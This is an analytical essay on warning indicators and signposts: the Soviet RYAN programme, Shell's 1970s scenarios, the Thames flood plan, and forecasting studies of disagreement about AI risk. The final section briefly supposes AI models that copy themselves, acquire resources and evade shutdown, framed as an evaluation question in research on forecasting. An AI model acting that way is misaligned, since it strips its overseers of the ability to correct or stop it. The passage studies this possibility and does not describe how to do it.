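In May 1981 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and the KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told a conference of senior KGB officers that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war. The programme they announced, RYAN, took its name from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". The Soviet leadership feared a sudden strike on its command posts, particularly from the Pershing II missiles that NATO was due to deploy in West Germany in late 1983. It wanted to learn of a decision to attack before any missiles were launched.

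The fullest surviving list is the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), a catalogue that the KGB sent to East Germany's secret police, the Stasi. It covers politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Collectors were to look for:

- an unusual number of official cars in the White House car park, and former presidents arriving in Washington
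- officials cancelling trips, coming home early from holiday or leaving receptions at the same moment
- campaigns for blood donors, particularly in suburbs and rural areas
- the closing of the largest museums, perhaps under the pretext of repairs
- the mass slaughter of livestock, with the meat put into long-term storage
- large military exercises, and troops kept in training areas on the pretext of an exercise

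A few items in the catalogue, such as crews loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft outside the normal alert force, would point specifically to an attack, but they were the hardest to see. Most of the political signs would appear in any serious crisis, including one in which Washington feared a Soviet attack, and a single late-night meeting could produce half a dozen of them at once.

*Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, 2014) introduces the Stasi's records of the programme. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, suspects that the KGB's planners based the indicators on the German invasion of 1941 and the Warsaw Pact's own preparations for war, which would explain why cattle were included. He found no sign that either service had ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would amount to a warning. The Stasi reported in 1986 that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators,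 but did not make clear whether what it saw was reassuring.

Much of what outsiders know about the effect on reporting comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. In February 1983 his station received instructions listing twenty tasks, including watching blood banks and the heads of churches and banks. Gordievsky described a vicious circle in which officers had to report alarming information even when they didn't believe it, and Moscow took alarm at the reports and asked for more.

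If officers send alarming reports because Moscow demands them, whether or not an attack is coming, each report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a hundred of them are no evidence of an attack. But if Moscow thought each report was twice as likely before an attack as in peacetime, and treated one report from each of five capitals as independent, it would multiply its odds of an attack by 32.

The Stasi files give some support to Gordievsky's account. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart Markus Wolf that the indicators needed revision and that "not getting deceived" was a problem. Wolf added a note that someone had to keep checking whether a given development was really a crisis. But the surviving monthly summaries, from 1986 to 1989, are not hysterical. For example, they describe a 1987 NATO nuclear exercise as an exercise.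 Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, remembered RYAN as regular reports that this or that country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days.

### What RYAN did in 1983

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the alarming version of events, RYAN had primed Soviet leaders to see the exercise as cover for a real attack, and the world came close to nuclear war.

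The best evidence of Soviet alarm is a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel with access to American intelligence files. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published the review. The board reported that Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions around the exercise, that Warsaw Pact air forces suspended other flights for a week, and that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. It concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger".

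The historian Simon Miles (2020) disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, finding that Warsaw Pact observers watched Able Archer calmly and that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, reaches a similar view from the Stasi files. He concludes that RYAN began in 1979 as a study of computers in intelligence analysis, started to operate only in 1984 and may never have worked fully. Nobody has been able to verify the urgent telegram about American bases that Gordievsky said he received during the exercise.

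The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Colom Piella accepts that Soviet forces made strange movements that nobody has satisfactorily explained, but denies that RYAN caused them. The timing supports him, because the KGB set up its central RYAN division only in July 1984 and the Stasi began collecting in earnest in 1985. RYAN could still have had some effect, since Gordievsky's instructions, if his published text is accurate, had reached London nine months before the exercise. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025) add to the evidence that the Soviet military feared an American first strike, but it could have had that fear without the KGB's counts of parked cars. There is therefore fairly good evidence that some Soviet forces took precautions, but poor evidence that the indicator list caused them to.

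The few records of what Soviet leaders said in private also don't show that the list changed their minds. Andropov told the head of the Stasi in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that the Americans wouldn't dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason.

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and decided not to raise the Western alert level in response. The board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him what the signs might mean. A matching alert would have given Soviet collectors real indicators to report.

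American analysts then explained the Soviet activity away. In a formal estimate in 1984, they stated strongly that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board later called the estimate overconfident and said that analysts, knowing the United States would not start a war, had wrongly assumed that the Kremlin knew it too. Ronald Reagan took the signs more seriously. In June 1984, after reading a CIA memorandum on a "rather stunning array of indicators", he called the events "really scary". This was only a partial update, because he had already written in his diary the previous November that the Soviets were "paranoid about being attacked" and that someone ought to reassure them.

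RYAN continued after tensions eased, and the KGB was still sending monthly summaries in April 1989. In the summary for September 1987, plans to eliminate intermediate-range missiles appeared under the usual heading about a sudden nuclear attack. The catalogue listed only signs of an attack and had no category for signs that the risk was falling.

### How good is the evidence for indicators?

American agencies heavily promoted structured techniques after their failure over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, but tested them very little. In the RAND study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) reviewed 63 finished papers. Eighteen used or mentioned a structured technique, and three contained a set of indicators. Scenarios were more common, but in one group of 20 papers, most of those with scenarios gave no concrete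 indicators of which one was coming true.

Reviewers assessing the papers' quality judged that those using structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes than the others. The reviewers could see which papers had used the techniques, and RAND did not check whether any of the forecasts came true. The sample was also small, and the reviewers presented their work as a pilot.

Experiments have given mixed results. Several tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts score evidence they already have against each explanation. This method is closely related to the indicator grid. Artner and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment and had little effect in another. In a 2004 experiment, the competing-hypotheses method reduced confirmation bias only among people with no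 professional background in intelligence. Tetlock's scenario exercises inflated experts' probabilities, which also counts against structured methods, although Heuer and Pherson reply that intelligence services use scenarios to prepare policymakers, not to predict.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports a later, more discouraging experiment, which compared analysts trained in the competing-hypotheses method with untrained colleagues on a probability problem. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly worse. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities to add up to 100 percent, and then averaging them across people, cut the error by 61 percent. So analysts can learn to recognise a diagnostic sign and still not know how far to revise their probabilities when they see it.

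None of these experiments tested an indicator list against real events. Grabo credits analysts who used indicators with forecasting both the North Korean attack of 1950 and China's entry into that war, and recalls a newcomer's objection that the analysts couldn't have done a very good job, because no one had believed them. But these are two successes remembered by an advocate of the method, and they don't show how often it raised false alarms. A count of correct reports wouldn't help much either. Grabo estimates that conditions are normal about 95 percent of the time, so a service that received no information could report "normal" every day and nearly always be right. Real warning crises would test a list, but she puts them at perhaps two a decade, so a service would need fifty years to collect ten.

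## Planning with signposts: Shell's oil scenarios and the Thames flood plan

Companies and public authorities often have to act before they are sure of a danger, because a refinery or a flood barrier takes years to build. In 1972 planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell told its managers to expect an oil crisis, but most of the company carried on as before. Since 2012 England's Environment Agency has tied the dates of London's flood works to measurements of the Thames, and in 2023 it brought some of those dates forward by ten to fifteen years.

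### Shell's scenarios before the oil shock

From 1965 Shell used a six-year planning system based on the assumption that existing trends would continue. Longer-range studies then suggested that the company couldn't go on expanding as it had. Spare oil capacity would soon disappear, the world would depend on the Persian Gulf for extra supply, and the Gulf's producers would hold back output to make their one valuable resource last.

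Shell began trying scenarios in 1971 as an alternative to forecasts. Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor with an interest in mysticism, directed the group that wrote them. Shell brought him in to win the attention of its senior executives, according to Harvard Business Review (2013). Wack gave his own account of what followed in *Scenarios* (1985).

The first set of scenarios described business as usual, a tripling of the tax that producing governments took on each barrel, slow economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. Top managers could not use them. Managers regularly bet millions on drilling in places that might be dry, but geology gave them a way to think about those bets, while the scenarios only listed what might happen.

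Shell's planners asked what each exporting country would want, which depended on how much oil it had and how much income it could usefully spend. Oil companies were counting on Saudi Arabia to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but at that rate it would earn far more than it could use. Iran could use the money, but its reserves would start to shrink within about five years, after which it would do better to raise prices than output. By Wack's account, no exporter had both ample oil and ample use for the income.

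In September 1972 the planners presented six new scenarios in two families. In the A family, a supply crisis arrived in 1975, when the exporters were due to renegotiate their price agreement with the oil companies. The three A scenarios differed in whether private enterprise, governments or nobody solved it. In the B family there was somehow enough oil, and the planners wrote these scenarios mainly to show managers how much they took for granted in their usual view of the future.

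One of them, the "three-miracles" scenario, first needed explorers to find huge reserves everywhere at once. Shell's own exploration staff gave each oil province, taken alone, a 30 percent chance of supplying its share. With three independent provinces, the chance that all would succeed is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3 percent. The second miracle was that exporters would willingly pump as much as consumers wanted and leave the money in the bank to lose value. The scenario left no spare capacity to deal with a war, accident or surge in demand, so the third miracle was that none would happen.

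The presentation persuaded top managers to adopt scenario planning in the central offices and larger operating companies, and to warn the governments of the main consuming countries. Wack thought the next level of managers was convinced too. But within months he found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios, though the rest had found them interesting.

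### What Shell's managers were told to watch for

Wack called the crisis "predetermined", meaning that its causes had already happened and only the consequences were still to come. He compared it to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which will reach each town downstream after a known number of days. He does not describe a list of signs for managers to check for.

The 1973 scenarios therefore treated the crisis as the expected outcome and left open when it would come, how large it would be and how countries would respond. The nearest things to signposts were two developments that could delay it. Explorers might find reserves on the scale of the Middle East's in a country that could spend the income, or the consuming countries might seize control of the producers. The planners ruled out both. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how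 much Shell would regret preparing too early.

That calculation can justify a policy update without much of a belief update. Suppose Shell loses one unit of profit if it prepares for a crisis that doesn't come, and five if it fails to prepare for one that does. Preparing is then the better choice whenever the probability of a crisis is above one in six, so a manager who thought the planners were probably wrong could still have had good reason to delay a refinery.

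Shell's planners updated on evidence before the 1973 oil shock. One B scenario required ten years of slow growth, which had looked plausible in the downturn of 1971. By early 1973 the industrial economies were booming, and the planners dropped it. Another required consuming governments to cut oil use at once. The planners dropped it after talking to those governments and concluding that they would react only once the crisis had arrived. Nobody had named either observation in advance as a signpost, but each contradicted a clearly stated condition of its scenario.

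### What changed after October 1973

Arab producers began their oil embargo in October 1973, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Shell's planners had correctly anticipated the kind of event and its cause in their A scenarios, but had dated it about two years too late.

Wack names few decisions that the scenarios changed. The planners had told managers in exploration and production that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and managers in refining and marketing that their business would become "a low-growth industry". They had also simulated the crisis at three points in the business cycle, which led Shell to prepare for a deeper recession than it would otherwise have expected. Shell gave its national companies more autonomy because the crisis would affect each country differently. Wack claims that this autonomy helped them adjust faster, and that the scenarios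 gave them a common vocabulary when they did.

Wack also admits that the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts, but those events would have convinced managers at every other oil company too. If the scenarios gave Shell an advantage, it must have come from the minority who acted early and from a faster response afterwards. Wack does not compare Shell with a rival to measure either.

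An editor's introduction to Wack's article describes a later success at Shell. After the Iran–Iraq war broke out, other oil companies stockpiled oil, but in 1981 Shell sold its excess before a glut lowered prices. However, a retrospective on Wack in the business magazine strategy+business describes costly Shell investments of the 1970s and 1980s that failed despite the scenarios, and concludes that most companies struggle to turn scenarios into effective decisions.

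Most of the favourable accounts of Shell's scenarios come from people close to the company. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, 2005) repeats Wack's view that forecasts fail when companies need them most, and Cornelius and Romani were Shell economists. Historians have also read the scenarios as arguments Shell used to answer claims by OPEC, the exporters' organisation, and the Club of Rome that oil was a limited resource. On that reading, the scenarios' accuracy matters less than whom they persuaded.

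Harvard Business Review's history maintains that Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction. That may fairly describe Wack's intent, since his stated aim after 1972 was to change how managers pictured the world. But a method that isn't meant to predict is hard to test. Planners who take credit for foreseeing the 1973 oil shock should also accept blame for the market turns they missed. If they say they weren't trying to predict, they should be able to show decisions that the scenarios changed.

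### Evidence from outside Shell

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) looked for such differences in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. In their field experiments, transport specialists judged long-term investments before and after considering how each would fare in a scenario. Scenarios raised the specialists' opinion of investments that proved useful in them and lowered their opinion of those that proved useless. The specialists' confidence in their judgments did not consistently fall, although advocates often say scenarios cure overconfidence. After working through several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible investments.

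Nothing had happened between the two judgments to justify a change, so the first result is as much a warning as an endorsement. Tetlock's experts also judged a future more probable after imagining it. The shift towards flexible investments is easier to defend, because an investment that can be changed later is worth more to someone who has just been reminded how uncertain the future is.

In *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance*, Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) rated how well multinational firms' foresight practices in 2008 matched the volatility and complexity of their business, and then looked at the firms' results in 2015. The firms whose practices matched their needs were 33 percent more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown 200 percent more. Firms with too little or too much foresight for their needs did worse than average.

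The good results of 2015 can't have funded the foresight of 2008, which came seven years earlier. But good management could have caused both, since a well-run company is likely to watch its markets closely and would probably have prospered anyway. The study also didn't trace any particular warning to a decision, so it can't show whether the successful firms had noticed something and acted on it or were just better at the rest of their business.

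### Finding the assumptions under a plan

Shell's planners started with the outside world and worked towards the company's decisions. Assumption-Based Planning, which researchers at RAND developed for the US Army, starts with an existing plan. The planner lists the plan's assumptions, then picks out those that are both "load-bearing" and "vulnerable", in the terms of Dewar's handbook. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would require major changes to the plan, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail within the plan's lifetime. Each assumption that is both needs a signpost. The planner also looks for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

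Shell's managers had an unwritten plan in 1972, which Wack summarises as finding oil, building refineries, ordering tankers and expanding markets. The plan depended on the assumption that exporters would produce whatever the market demanded, since refineries and tankers are worth little without oil. That assumption was vulnerable because some exporters could not spend what they already earned.

A suitable signpost would have been a major exporter choosing to leave oil in the ground. In February 1972 the trade newsletter *Platt's Oilgram* quoted Saudi Arabia's oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, saying that this would be far more profitable than selling the oil and putting the money in banks. Managers who had written the assumption down could have recognised his remark as a direct challenge to it. Shell attempted a shaping action when it informed the consuming governments, since an early cut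 in consumption would have eased the crisis. Postponing a refinery would have been a hedge.

The method yields no signpost for an assumption that nobody thinks to write down. A signpost is also useless if it appears too late for the planner to respond. Yamani's remark came 20 months before the embargo, which was enough time to cancel a tanker order but not to develop another fuel. Wack estimated that even a wartime effort could not have produced one before the 1980s.

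### How the Thames plan sets its dates

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan allows for that response time in every date it sets. The government approved the plan in 2012 to protect London and the land downstream against tidal flooding. The sea off south-east England is rising, but nobody knows how fast it will rise later in the century. The original plan assumed a rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 and allowed for up to 2.7 metres. Its planners drew up four packages of works. Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* explains that they could speed up or slow down each package to match the rise in sea level.

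Walls along the Thames protect London from ordinary high tides. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, closes against storm tides, which occur when a North Sea storm pushes extra water up the estuary. Downstream of the barrier, the walls have to keep out both kinds of tide.

The two stretches of river therefore have different thresholds. For the downstream stretch, London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the threshold as a water level at Southend, near the river's mouth. Engineers must finish raising the walls before the water level with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year exceeds 5.24 metres above the national zero point for heights.

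Upstream, the threshold is an average of 50 barrier closures a year. The agency shuts the gates whenever it forecasts a tide that would spill over the upstream walls, so closures become more frequent as the sea rises. Above 50 a year, engineers would not have enough time for maintenance, and the barrier might fail when London needed it. Higher walls let higher tides pass safely up the river, so the barrier can close less often.

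The paper *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* explains how planners using this method find the latest safe date for a decision. They project when an indicator will reach its threshold, then subtract the time needed to plan and build. They regularly compare the recorded values with the projection and move the date if necessary.

The decision about the barrier's future can be worked backwards in this way. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* expects the present barrier to stop giving the required protection against storm tides in 2070. Suppose that this will happen when the sea has risen 45 centimetres above its 2025 level, and that storm tides rise exactly as fast as the average sea level. At an average of 10 millimetres a year, 45 centimetres takes 45 years, which gives 2070. Allowing 30 years for design, approval and construction,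 the government has to choose a replacement or an upgrade by 2040. The 45 centimetres is an invented figure that fits the plan's real dates, and it shows how much depends on the speed of the rise:

| Average rise after 2025 | Barrier falls short | Latest decision |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 mm a year | 2085 | 2055 |
| 10 mm a year | 2070 | 2040 |
| 15 mm a year | 2055 | 2025 |

The same rise would take until 2150 at the 3.6 millimetres a year that the Southend gauge recorded between 1990 and 2018. The plan's dates therefore depend much more on the acceleration that climate scientists project than on the rise so far.

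### Which indicators moved and which dates changed

The Thames plan lists ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the flood walls, barrier closures, and the number of people and homes at risk. The Environment Agency checks them every five years and revises the whole plan every ten.

The first check left every date in the plan unchanged. In its 2016 summary, the Environment Agency estimated that the sea level rose about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than projected in the plan. The agency found no trend in storm surges, peak river flows or closures.

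This restraint looks sensible given the second check. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) used the longer period from 1990 to 2018 and found sea level rise of 3.6 millimetres a year, close to the original projection. The population at risk had grown by 14 percent since 2009, to 1.42 million. The share of walls in the required condition had fallen from 98.6 to 97.5 percent, just below the target of 98. Barrier closures still had not increased by a statistically significant amount.

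In the stormy winter of 2013–14, however, the barrier closed 50 times, exactly the limit. Most years had seen five closures or fewer. The agency said in Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long-term flood plans* that the limit was an average over time. A decade with one year of 50 closures and nine years of 5 averages fewer than 10 a year. Many of that winter's closures were also a response to swollen rivers, and the plan is to stop using the barrier for river floods by 2035.

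The agency did change dates in 2023, after its first full revision. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives most of the changes:

| Deadline | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls, first stage | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream walls, first stage | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the future of the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| New or upgraded barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
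| Raise upstream walls, second stage | 2100 | 2090 |

The fifteen-year change for the upstream walls came mainly from better projections. The agency adopted a high scenario from the 2018 national climate projections, in which sea level rises 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. It also raised its estimate of the present height of spring tides, the highest of the regular tides. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* credits a new computer model as well, which simulates many possible futures and counts the closures in each. The model allows for natural cycles that make tides higher in some years than in others, so closures could reach the limit sooner than a smooth rise in sea level would suggest.

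The agency moved up the date for choosing the barrier's future for a different reason. The threshold stayed at 2070, but the agency decided that planning and approval would take ten years longer than it had assumed. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Because the deadline is still 2040, that planning has to begin between 2025 and 2030.

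So the agency updated its policies, but not because a measured indicator crossed a threshold. The updates also don't show that its beliefs about sea level changed much. The agency chose the high scenario as a precaution, because a flood in London would be so costly, and said only that a rise of 1.15 metres was within the range of possible outcomes. The observed rise could not have shown which projection was right, because it was similar to both the original and the new high one, and the two diverge clearly only later in the century.

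### A warning in 2026

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The Greenwich Wire (2026), which summarised the report, says this is because the gates are being used more often than the agency had anticipated. Closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build.

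By the plan's own method, these figures make the 2040 deadline too late. If a barrier takes 30 years to build, one needed by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one needed by 2050 required a decision by 2020. The 2050 deadline for the upstream walls would also be too late, unless the agency can reduce closures another way. Officials appear to have changed their estimate of how long the barrier will last. The agency responded publicly that it was "actively assessing options", but gave no new date.

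The report also shows that an indicator can quickly become important after years without a clear trend. Engineers expected the barrier to last until 2030, and the agency later extended that estimate to 2070. If the new warning is right, the extension was too long.

### Why the Thames plan was easier to update

The Thames planners have time to respond, and a review every five years is frequent enough when a decision takes decades to carry out. The Israeli general staff had only days in 1973. Shell had about a year between its first clear warning and the embargo, much less than it needed to redirect a business built on growth.

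The planners also agreed on what to measure before the results came in. The Southend record goes back to 1911, and barrier closures are easy to count. The people who read the tide gauge have no reason to report a higher number just because London expects one, whereas KGB officers had reason to report the signs of nuclear war that their superiors expected. Planners still have to use judgment in choosing a projection and the length of the period used to calculate a trend, and those choices affected the dates more than the readings did.

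Scheduled reviews require the agency to publish a conclusion even when nothing has changed. In 2016 it concluded that the dates should stay the same. This makes the later changes more credible, because the agency had shown it would not bring the dates forward at every slightly high reading.

The Thames plan is probably easier to update because nobody has to admit a mistake. It fixes the heights of the walls and treats their dates as provisional, so an official who moves a deadline from 2065 to 2050 is following the plan. A Shell manager who accepted the A scenarios had to accept that the expansion he had spent his career on was over. Tetlock's hedgehogs were in a similar position when a forecast failed.

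The Environment Agency is the plan's named owner and sets the dates, but it has limited control over the defences. It maintains only 12 percent of the more than 3,000 fixed defences, or 39 percent by length, and companies, councils and private landowners look after the rest. If an owner in London refuses to do the work, an 1879 act lets the agency do it and recover the cost. Elsewhere, the agency has no express power to make owners do the work.

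It doesn't have all the money either. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the plan's cost at £16.2 billion, about 50 percent more than in 2012, and acknowledges that the government won't cover all of it. The agency promised to publish a strategy by 2025 for closing the gap, including a proposal to pay for the barrier's replacement.

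## The search for signposts that would settle the dispute over AI risk

Everyone involved in the Thames plan interprets a rising tide gauge the same way, but people who disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity have no such shared indicator. The Forecasting Research Institute ran two studies in 2022 and 2023 to look for one. Tetlock co-authored both, and the method resembles his reputational bets because participants stated in advance how much a future event would change their minds.

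The researchers were looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger disputed question. In these studies, the larger question was whether AI would wipe out or nearly wipe out humanity by 2100. A crux whose answer is known by 2030 could serve as a signpost for the rest of the century.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change each of their minds. The project followed a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters discussed the risk of extinction but barely influenced each other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments for worrying.

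The researchers therefore recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants and gave them more time. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for cruxes.

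The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

The sceptics can take little credit for that five-point fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the rapidly growing response to AI from governments and the public in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of the three went from 60 percent to 30. A fourth cited a better understanding, possibly gained from the discussions, of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

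Misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock well either. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than eight weeks.

### Measuring what a crux is worth

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and gave four questions about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then worked out how likely each participant should think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

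They ranked the questions by value of information, which is high when an event is reasonably likely and would also change the forecaster's mind. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, the report on the institute's other study, explain the formula. If U is the catastrophe and c is the crux event,

value of information = P(c) × D(P(U if c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U if not c), P(U))

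D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. Then D(p, q) is how much better she can expect to score by forecasting p rather than q, if p is the right probability. The value of information is the improvement in her score that she expects from learning the answer to the crux.

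Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 percent and finds a crux with a 20 percent chance of happening. It would have to be good news, because her estimate would fall to 6.2 percent if it happened and rise to 29.7 percent if it didn't. The numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 comes to 25. The forum post *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the formula as computer code with logarithms to base 10, and on that scale the calculation is:

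- if the event happens: D(0.062, 0.25) = −0.03754 + 0.09112 = 0.05358
- if it doesn't: D(0.297, 0.25) = 0.02222 − 0.01976 = 0.00246
- value of information: 0.2 × 0.05358 + 0.8 × 0.00246 = 0.0127

The result means little until it is compared with the most she could learn. Finding out for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.25 × log(1/0.25) + 0.75 × log(1/0.75), or 0.244 in base-10 logarithms. The crux is worth 5.2 percent of that, and this percentage is the same in any base.

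The researchers chose this example to match their results. The best question in the study was worth 5.3 percent of a crystal ball for the median concerned participant and 9.5 percent for the median sceptic.

The sceptics' figure depends heavily on logarithms. The matching example is a sceptic at 1 percent whose crux would raise her estimate to 3.37 percent or lower it to 0.41 percent. If uncertainty is instead measured as p(1 − p), which counts changes in percentage points, her crux removes only 1.4 percent of it, while the concerned participant's removes 4.7 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms because they think a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent. That is reasonable for studying what would change a sceptic's mind, but a crux that is very informative on the logarithmic scale can still leave her far from her opponents.

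### The best shared crux

The question expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". When the researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, one of the two versions of this question was the best available for 49 of the 121 pairs.

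They illustrate it with the median pair, a sceptic they call Blake, at 0.2 percent, and a concerned participant they call Yael, at 22.9 percent. If an evaluator reported the three abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5 percent and Blake to 0.22, so the gap between them would widen from 22.7 points to about 30.3. If no evaluator did, Yael would fall to 19.4 percent, Blake would hardly move, and the gap would shrink to 19.2. The researchers weighted these results by a compromise between the pair's probabilities, 22 percent, and reported an expected gap of 21.48 points. (Simply averaging the two gaps gives 21.7. The published figure applies the percentage reduction on the logarithmic scale to the original gap.)

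So even the best signpost brings this pair closer only if the event doesn't happen. The expected gap depends on whose probability is used. Yael gave the event a 31.5 percent chance, which makes the expected gap 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7 points. That equals the starting gap, as it should when Yael is consistent and Blake's estimate barely moves. Blake gave the event a 15 percent chance, which makes the expected gap 20.9 points. The expected narrowing therefore comes from the sceptic's greater confidence that the dangerous abilities won't appear.

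The concerned group also disagreed about what the event would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others thought it would be reassuring that evaluators had caught the danger in time, or expected the event to provoke governments to act. The sceptics mostly agreed that it would be a bad sign, and the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, to 1 percent. But the median sceptic gave the event only a 1 percent chance of happening.

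### Why there may be no deciding signpost

In principle, a single signpost could settle a large disagreement. In an invented example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and Bob at 40 percent. They agree that extinction is 90 percent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. Alice gives that growth a 1 percent chance and Bob 44 percent. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they will almost agree.

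The real participants disagreed about whether an event would happen and also about what would follow from it. If they had all learned that an evaluator would find the three abilities, the median concerned participant would have put the risk at 25 percent and the median sceptic at 1 percent. If they had learned that no evaluator would find them, the concerned median would have been 22.8 percent and the sceptical median 0.1 percent.

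Because the sceptics started with such low estimates, they must think any event that could convert them very unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can consistently see at most a 10 percent chance of ever raising her estimate to 1 percent, and at most a 0.5 percent chance of raising it to 20 percent, where the concerned group ended. Concerned participants had more room to move. Someone at 25 percent could consistently think it 75 percent likely that she will end up near zero, but only if the other result would make her almost certain of catastrophe. None of the questions came close to that.

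Much of the dispute also concerns the decades after 2030. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic did not expect this until 2450. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes within a thousand years was 40 percent among concerned participants and 30 percent among sceptics.

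This helps to explain why several popular signposts were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate of the risk if the American economy grew by 4 percent a year until 2030, if AI wrote apps that reached the top ten, or if the American government required companies to test AI before releasing it. The groups also gave similar chances, 65 and 70 percent, to AI reliably writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would stay the same whether or not that happened.

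Even a dramatic event might not settle the dispute, because the two sides could still disagree about what it meant. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43 percent chance and the median sceptic 2 percent. But ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would do neither. The growth could mean that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, or that people had enough control over it to use it profitably.

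Many weaker signs might still settle the dispute gradually. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants how they would respond to several events together. Their answers about single events can't simply be added up, because if AI evades shutdown, it is also more likely to do other alarming things.

### Why the two groups watched for different things

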